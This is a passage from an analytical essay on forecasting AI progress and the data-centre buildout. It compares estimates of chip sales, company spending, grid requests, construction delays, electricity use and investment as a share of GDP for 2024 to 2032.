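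The paper treats the time horizon as a function of a training run's effective compute. It then assumes that compute for experiments is what limits the search for better algorithms. In the long run,

growth rate of algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute,

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A slowdown in compute therefore reduces both parts of effective compute. If compute for training and experiments grows half as fast (on a logarithmic scale), the time horizon also grows half as fast and doubles every 14 months.

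Parker Whitfill and his co-authors checked one part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, time horizon rose with training compute at a similar slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers split compute between model size and data. The test covers only two families and does not check the assumption about experiments.

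They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows:

- An agent that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.
- An agent that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies.

The second delay is longer because its milestone is further away, so more of the progress towards it happens after the slowdown. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a similar effect over a longer period. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Another increase as large as the one in the six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

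McCandlish's disclosure does not directly contradict the time-horizon model, because the model's main input is all the compute a company uses for research, which kept growing. But the model also assumes that training runs and experiments grow together. The paper estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5x a year. If the compute used in training runs had been growing 4x a year and then stopped growing while experiments continued as before, effective compute would grow 3.5x a year instead of 14x. That is a little under half as fast on a logarithmic scale, so the time horizon would double about every 15 months.

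The limited data from 2026 point to faster progress. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI did not cut its spending in that period, so the result does not test the effect of a spending slowdown. Larger training runs could explain some of the acceleration. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

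The time-horizon model would fail if AI systems did enough of the research that new ideas no longer depended mainly on compute. Whitfill and his co-authors assume this will not happen. McCandlish expects AI to do more of the work on algorithms, which could speed up progress even if training runs hardly grow. In that case, a compute slowdown would delay the milestones by less than the paper predicts.

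## Forecasting the data-centre buildout, 2024 to 2026

Companies can keep the size of a training run secret, but they can't easily hide a building site the size of a village or a bill for tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Forecasters of data centres therefore have better evidence than forecasters of training runs. They still disagree by a factor of two about how much capacity the world will add in 2027, partly because they use different methods:

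| Method | What goes in | How far ahead it works | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting sites | Satellite images, permits, announcements | One to two years | Missing sites, projects that exist only on paper, owners who pause work |
| Extending chip sales | Chip makers' revenue, chip prices and speeds | As long as the trend lasts | Choice of starting date, uneven product cycles |
| Adding up spending plans | Companies' guidance to investors | About a year | Plans that change within months, rented buildings |
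| Grid-connection requests | Utilities' lists of applicants | Five years or more | Duplicate and speculative requests |

### Chip sales

Most chip makers don't publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from its quarterly revenue. It splits the revenue among chip models using remarks in earnings reports, then divides each share by an estimated price. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, errors of about 8% and 15%.

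Epoch AI's estimate of growth in quarterly chip sales fell from 3.3x a year in January 2026 (doubling every 7 months) to 2.5x in October (doubling every 9 months). Most of the drop is because the October estimate starts later and leaves out the 2023 rush for H100s, when sales grew roughly 6x.

Epoch AI published the January data, so the effect of the starting date is easy to calculate. Lines fitted to the complete quarters up to September 2025 have these growth rates:

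| Line starts | All chip makers | Nvidia and Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 | 3.9x a year | 3.6x a year |
| First quarter of 2024 | 2.7x | 2.9x |

Moving the starting date lowers the rate for all makers from 3.9x to 2.7x, and adding another year of data lowers it only to 2.5x. The right-hand column is a fairer comparison over the longer period, because the data on AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024. In Epoch AI's table, those companies supplied a quarter of the computing capacity sold in early 2024, so their sudden appearance makes the longer line too steep. Epoch AI thought the missing earlier data made little difference, since those companies made less than 10% of the chips. The published 3.3x is lower than either long-run rate, probably because Epoch AI's line includes the last quarter of 2025, for which it had only partial data. Adding that quarter lowers the 3.9x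 rate to 3.4x.

Growth slowed around the start of 2024. Sales grew 5.9x between the fourth quarters of 2022 and 2023, and 2.9x between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI also found signs of further slowing since 2024, but these weren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips, Rubin, which had brought in no revenue by July 2026. An older Epoch AI analysis found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown 2.3x a year since 2019, so the growth in 2023 looks like the exception.

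Forecasts based on a few quarters of sales are risky because deliveries are so uneven. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. Compared with the year-earlier figures in the January data, shipments were up 1.6x in the second quarter and 2.5x in the third.

The stock of chips follows sales with a delay. It grew 3.3x in the year to September 2025, from 5.0 million to 16.5 million H100e, because most of the chips in use were new. Dean had forecast growth of 2.25x a year in AI 2027, which was too slow for that year. If quarterly sales then grew at 2.5x a year, the stock reached about 35 million H100e by the end of June 2026. Most of the data behind January's total of "more than 15 million" ended in October 2025, which explains much of the gap between that total and the 44 million implied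 by the July count of large sites.

Market analysts expected chip sales to level off much sooner. UKTIN's *Omdia* describes a forecast by the research firm Omdia, apparently from 2024, that annual sales of AI chips for data centres would grow 14% a year, from $78 billion in 2024 to $151 billion in 2029. Nvidia alone took in $111 billion from AI computing in the nine months to October 2025. The 2025 sales in Epoch AI's table total $154 billion, even with most of the last quarter missing, so the market reached Omdia's 2029 level about four years early.

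### Company spending plans

Large technology companies tell investors how much they plan to spend, usually for the current year. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, added up the capital expenditure of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. The total rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion by 2025, and was projected to exceed $800 billion in 2026.

Year-ahead forecasts of this spending have been too low. Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025 that Wall Street analysts' average forecast for spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 was $527 billion. If the total is $800 billion, that forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5. Goldman Sachs also noted that analysts had expected growth of about 20% at the start of both 2024 and 2025, but spending grew by more than 50% each year, so those forecasts were too low by a factor of at least 1.25.

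The analysts did no better than a simple extrapolation. Growth from $97 billion to $400 billion in five years is 1.33x a year, and one more year at that rate gives

$400 billion × 1.33 ≈ $530 billion,

almost exactly their average forecast. Estimates also kept rising after the year had begun. In April 2026, TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) put the year's spending at nearly $700 billion.

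A spending total is also hard to convert into computing capacity, because it includes warehouses and offices and can leave out buildings a company rents from a developer. A forecaster who adds the developer's construction costs to the value of the lease counts the same building twice. Leases have become too large to leave out, but their total is unclear. Ontiveros and colleagues put the leases signed in 2026 at $1.3 trillion in the subtitle of their article and at slightly under $1 trillion in the text.

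Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200 MW AI campus costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure. That is $41 billion per gigawatt, so $800 billion would pay for about 20 GW.

How long spending can keep doubling depends increasingly on lenders. Epoch AI calculated in June that the five companies' capital expenditure would begin to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. In August, Epoch AI studied Anthropic's finances and concluded that a lack of funding was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing.

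### Requests for grid connections

A large data centre needs a connection to the electricity grid, so utilities keep lists of applicants and the power each one wants. These lists extend further into the future than the other evidence, but they are the least reliable, because a developer still choosing a site may apply in several places and an application used to cost very little.

Texas is the most extreme example. By April 2026, ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, was assessing requests for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it for data centres. The grid's record demand is about 85 GW. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) classes 311 GW of the requests as "phantom" demand. It reports that speculative applications slowed after a Texas law required applicants to prove control of the site and pay a fee of at least $100,000.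 By June, requests from large users across the United States had passed 1,000 GW, more than the country's peak demand.

Planners therefore discount the lists. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), the California Energy Commission adjusts utilities' figures for how likely each project is, how much of its capacity it will use and how quickly it will grow. Suppose that developers have asked for 10 GW. If planners expect 40% of it to go ahead, to use 70% of its capacity and to reach half its final size by the forecast date, then expected demand is

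10 GW × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4 GW.

PJM, the grid operator for much of the eastern United States, lowered its forecast of peak demand through 2032 because of similar rules. *AI for AI* (2026) cites a 2025 ERCOT forecast of 33 GW of new data-centre demand, less than a tenth of what developers had requested by the following April.

The discounts are based mostly on judgement. If demand for AI fell, many developers would withdraw at once, so planners who treat each project's risk as independent will forecast too narrow a range. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) uses McKinsey's successive forecasts of American capacity in 2030 as an example of "forecast drift", and recommends revising forecasts as projects pass milestones on the way to construction.

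### Construction sites and delays in 2026

Counting sites avoids most phantom projects, as long as the forecaster checks that construction is under way. Epoch AI tracks sites using satellite images and permits, and in September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. The largest sites take less than two years to go from empty land to operation, so most of the large sites opening in 2027 should already be visible.

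Sightline Climate, a research firm, tracks 777 large data centres announced since 2024, with a combined capacity of 190 GW. Developers planned to open at least 16 GW in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and building usually takes 12 to 18 months (Utility Dive, 2026). Sightline concluded that 30–50% of the year's capacity was unlikely to open before 2027. This was a forecast of delays, but it led to headlines in early 2026 that half of the year's American data centres faced delay or cancellation.

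Delays were also common in 2025. Semafor reported that 26% of the 110 projects due that year were late and another 10% had quietly changed their opening dates. Even so, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that a record of nearly 6 GW opened in 2025 and that 2026 was on course to beat it.

The 30–50% figure appeared again in July, when *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed it to the energy firm Currence. Currence gave the same figures as Sightline (777 sites, 190 GW, 16 GW and 5 GW), so its report adds no new evidence.

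Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis objected that Sightline's list left out many ordinary projects. They wrote that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction on their own sites. They also thought that most of the supposedly delayed capacity never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. One developer had announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW to open that year, but satellite images showed no construction.

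Chip sales support the objection that the list is incomplete. According to Epoch AI, the AI chips sold in the first nine months of 2025 can draw about 5.5 GW on their own, and roughly twice that with servers and cooling. Sightline counted less than 6 GW of new data centres in the whole year. Some of the chips went into older buildings and some were probably still uninstalled, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

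Knuhtsen and colleagues also describe real delays:

- **Nebius, New Jersey.** The developer, DataOne, promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. Only about 25 MW was running in mid-December. Suppliers delivered late, and installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the walls. The first 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, although DataOne had planned for four.
- **Oracle, New Mexico.** Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027. SemiAnalysis expects 2029, because the site depends on a gas pipeline that has no approved route.

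Satellite images can show that a site is behind schedule, but not what its owner will decide. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that Microsoft had frozen several of its own projects even though they had power and all the necessary approvals, so a forecaster who counted permits would have included them.

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that 16 American projects ended after local opposition in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier, according to a count by the firm Relae. Local governments stopped eleven, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae valued the planned investment at $64 billion. At $41 billion per gigawatt, that is about 1.6 GW, or nearly 5 GW if the value covers only buildings and power. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* gives a figure of $130 billion for the first quarter, but that includes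 delayed projects.

Most projects that local opposition stops are at an early stage, with no equipment on order, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Cancellations in 2026 should therefore have little effect on capacity in 2027 and a larger effect from 2028.

### 25 GW or 50 GW in 2027?

In October, SemiAnalysis raised its forecast of the capacity the world would add in 2027 from 43 GW to at least 50 GW. Gerstner had guessed it would be closer to 25 GW. The firm's best evidence is 40 campuses with more than 24 GW in advanced construction, all due in 2027 and most more than half finished. Those sites alone would nearly match Gerstner's total. However, the firm sells this data to investors and builders, and outsiders can't check most of it. The firm also pointed out that its 2026 forecasts for North America had changed by less than 5% in six months, but that stability doesn't show the forecasts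 were accurate.

Other counts are much lower. CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) quotes Sightline's finding from the spring that only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW announced for 2027 was under construction. TechInsights expected the world to add a little over 100 GW in five years, or about 20 GW a year.

The trends in chips and spending offer a rough check. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year from their level in late 2025, chip makers will sell about 90 million H100e in 2027. Van Nieuwerburgh gives a power draw of 142 kW for a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or 170 kW with cooling and other losses. Each rack is equivalent to about 182 H100s, so

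170 kW ÷ 182 = 0.94 kW per H100e.

Computing capacity per watt in OpenAI's fleet has grown about 1.3x a year. Two more years at that rate would lower the power needed per H100-equivalent (H100e) to about 0.55 kW, so 90 million H100e would need about 50 GW, the same as SemiAnalysis's forecast. 25 GW would be enough only if sales grew no more than about 1.3x in 2027.

The money points to a lower number. At $41 billion per gigawatt,

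- 25 GW costs about $1.0 trillion
- 43 GW costs about $1.8 trillion
- 50 GW costs about $2.1 trillion

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capital expenditure on AI was close to $1 trillion a year. Gerstner's guess requires almost no growth in spending, while SemiAnalysis's requires it to double again. That is possible, since the five large companies doubled their spending between 2025 and 2026. They will also have paid for some of 2027's capacity in 2026.

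Gerstner's forecast of 25 GW looks too low, because chip sales and spending would both have to slow abruptly for it to be right. The case for 50 GW is weaker, because it requires both trends to continue and most of the sites to open on time. SemiAnalysis itself warns that shortages of memory and processors may limit computing in 2027 and 2028 more than shortages of buildings and power.

### Aschenbrenner's clusters

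Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the best-known forecasts of the buildout in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training clusters to grow tenfold every two years. Two of the dates have come due:

| Year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100e and 100 MW | Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100e in September 2024, which needs about 140 MW |
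| 2026 | 1 million H100e and 1 GW | Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100e and 946 MW |
| 2028 | 10 million H100e and 10 GW | Not yet due |

The 2024 figure required little forecasting, because companies were already building clusters of that size. The 2026 figure, which did require forecasting, was within about 10% of the outcome. The size of the largest site also stayed close to the forecast path between those years. Tenfold growth over two years from Colossus 1 gives about 250,000 H100e for June 2025, when Epoch AI estimates the largest site had 300,000.

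However, Aschenbrenner meant clusters for training a single model. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with other companies, and no public estimate shows a training run that used close to the whole site. The forecast was right about the size of the facility, but nobody outside the companies can tell whether it was right about training.

The 2028 figures will be harder to reach. If the record for computing capacity keeps doubling every seven months, it will pass 10 million H100e by the end of 2028. But the record for power capacity has been doubling only every ten months, which would bring it to about 6 GW by then. The largest planned capacity among the leading sites listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* is only 2.7 GW, at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin in May 2028.

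Aschenbrenner's forecast of spending was less accurate. Although he was one of the most bullish forecasters of 2024, he predicted that total investment in AI would be about $500 billion in 2026, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for capital expenditure alone.

### Electricity

Berkeley Lab reported in December 2024 that data centres had used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023, and projected that their share would reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028. Steady growth to those levels would have put the share at 5.2% to 6.6% in 2025. *AI for AI* gives 4.8% for that year, or just over 200 TWh, so the early data are a little below the projection. From 2025, the share would have to grow by 12% a year to reach 6.7% by 2028, or by 36% a year to reach 12%.

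Electricity data take time to catch up with construction. By Epoch AI's estimate, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. If the country also gets 72% of a 43 GW buildout in 2027, and the new sites run at 70% of capacity on average, they will use

43 GW × 0.72 × 0.7 × 8,760 hours ≈ 190 TWh a year.

That is about 4.5% of American electricity from a single year's construction. Added to the 4.8% share in 2025 and the demand from data centres opened in 2026, it would put the total in the upper half of Berkeley Lab's range. Gerstner's 25 GW would add about 2.6 percentage points, and the total would probably be in the lower half.

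The International Energy Agency's projection is harder to reconcile with the pace of construction. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) cites the agency's figure of about 945 TWh worldwide in 2030, or 3% of the world's electricity. Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, as *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026) also reports, so the projection implies growth of 15% a year. Running at 70% of capacity, 43 GW of new data centres would consume about 264 TWh a year, half of the increase the agency expects over six years. If SemiAnalysis is even roughly right about 2027, the agency's projection will be far too low, unlike most electricity forecasts made between 1999 and 2015.

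### Van Nieuwerburgh, Greenstein and 3% of GDP

Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimated in September 2026 that the United States would complete 183 GW of data centres by 2032 and another 118 GW later. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 GW would cost about $7.5 trillion. Developers would also spend money by 2032 on projects they would finish later, which brings the total for 2025 to 2032 to $10.3 trillion. That is an average of about $1.3 trillion a year, or 3.63% of GDP, a larger share than America's canal, railway or electrification booms took.

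Shane Greenstein, an economist who studies the computing industry, replied in October with *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* (Greenstein, 2026). He mainly objected to how people were using the number. Van Nieuwerburgh had taken a consulting firm's records of thousands of existing and planned projects and asked how the country could finance them. A forecast would have to estimate what is likely after prices, bottlenecks and politics have affected those plans, and give probabilities for several outcomes. Greenstein thinks nearly 3% of GDP is unlikely but half of the projected investment is plausible.

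A later draft changed the estimate to 188 GW, nearly $9 trillion and 3.2% of GDP, so the dollar total fell by more than $1 trillion while the capacity rose slightly. Greenstein saw this as another reason not to treat any version as a forecast.

Greenstein is right about the method, but readers had some reason to take the number for a forecast. Van Nieuwerburgh's abstract is conditional, describing what a 183 GW buildout "would require", but the introduction states less carefully that "183 GW is completed by 2032" and that this "will trigger about $10.3 trillion dollars of investment".

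Greenstein's figure is half of Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.2%, or 1.6% of GDP, not much higher than actual spending in early 2026. Epoch AI found that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking had reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter, double its share before the AI boom. The two measures may not cover exactly the same things, but it seems spending would have to level off almost immediately to match Greenstein's figure. Matching Van Nieuwerburgh's would require spending to more than double as a share of GDP and stay there for years.

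The disagreement depends largely on how much capacity the world will add each year, which SemiAnalysis and Gerstner also dispute. If the United States builds 72% of new capacity, a world total of 43 GW a year means 31 GW a year in America. Six years at that pace, from 2027 to 2032, would add 186 GW, slightly more than Van Nieuwerburgh's original total. At Gerstner's 25 GW a year worldwide, the United States would add 108 GW over the same period, which is closer to the half that Greenstein finds plausible.
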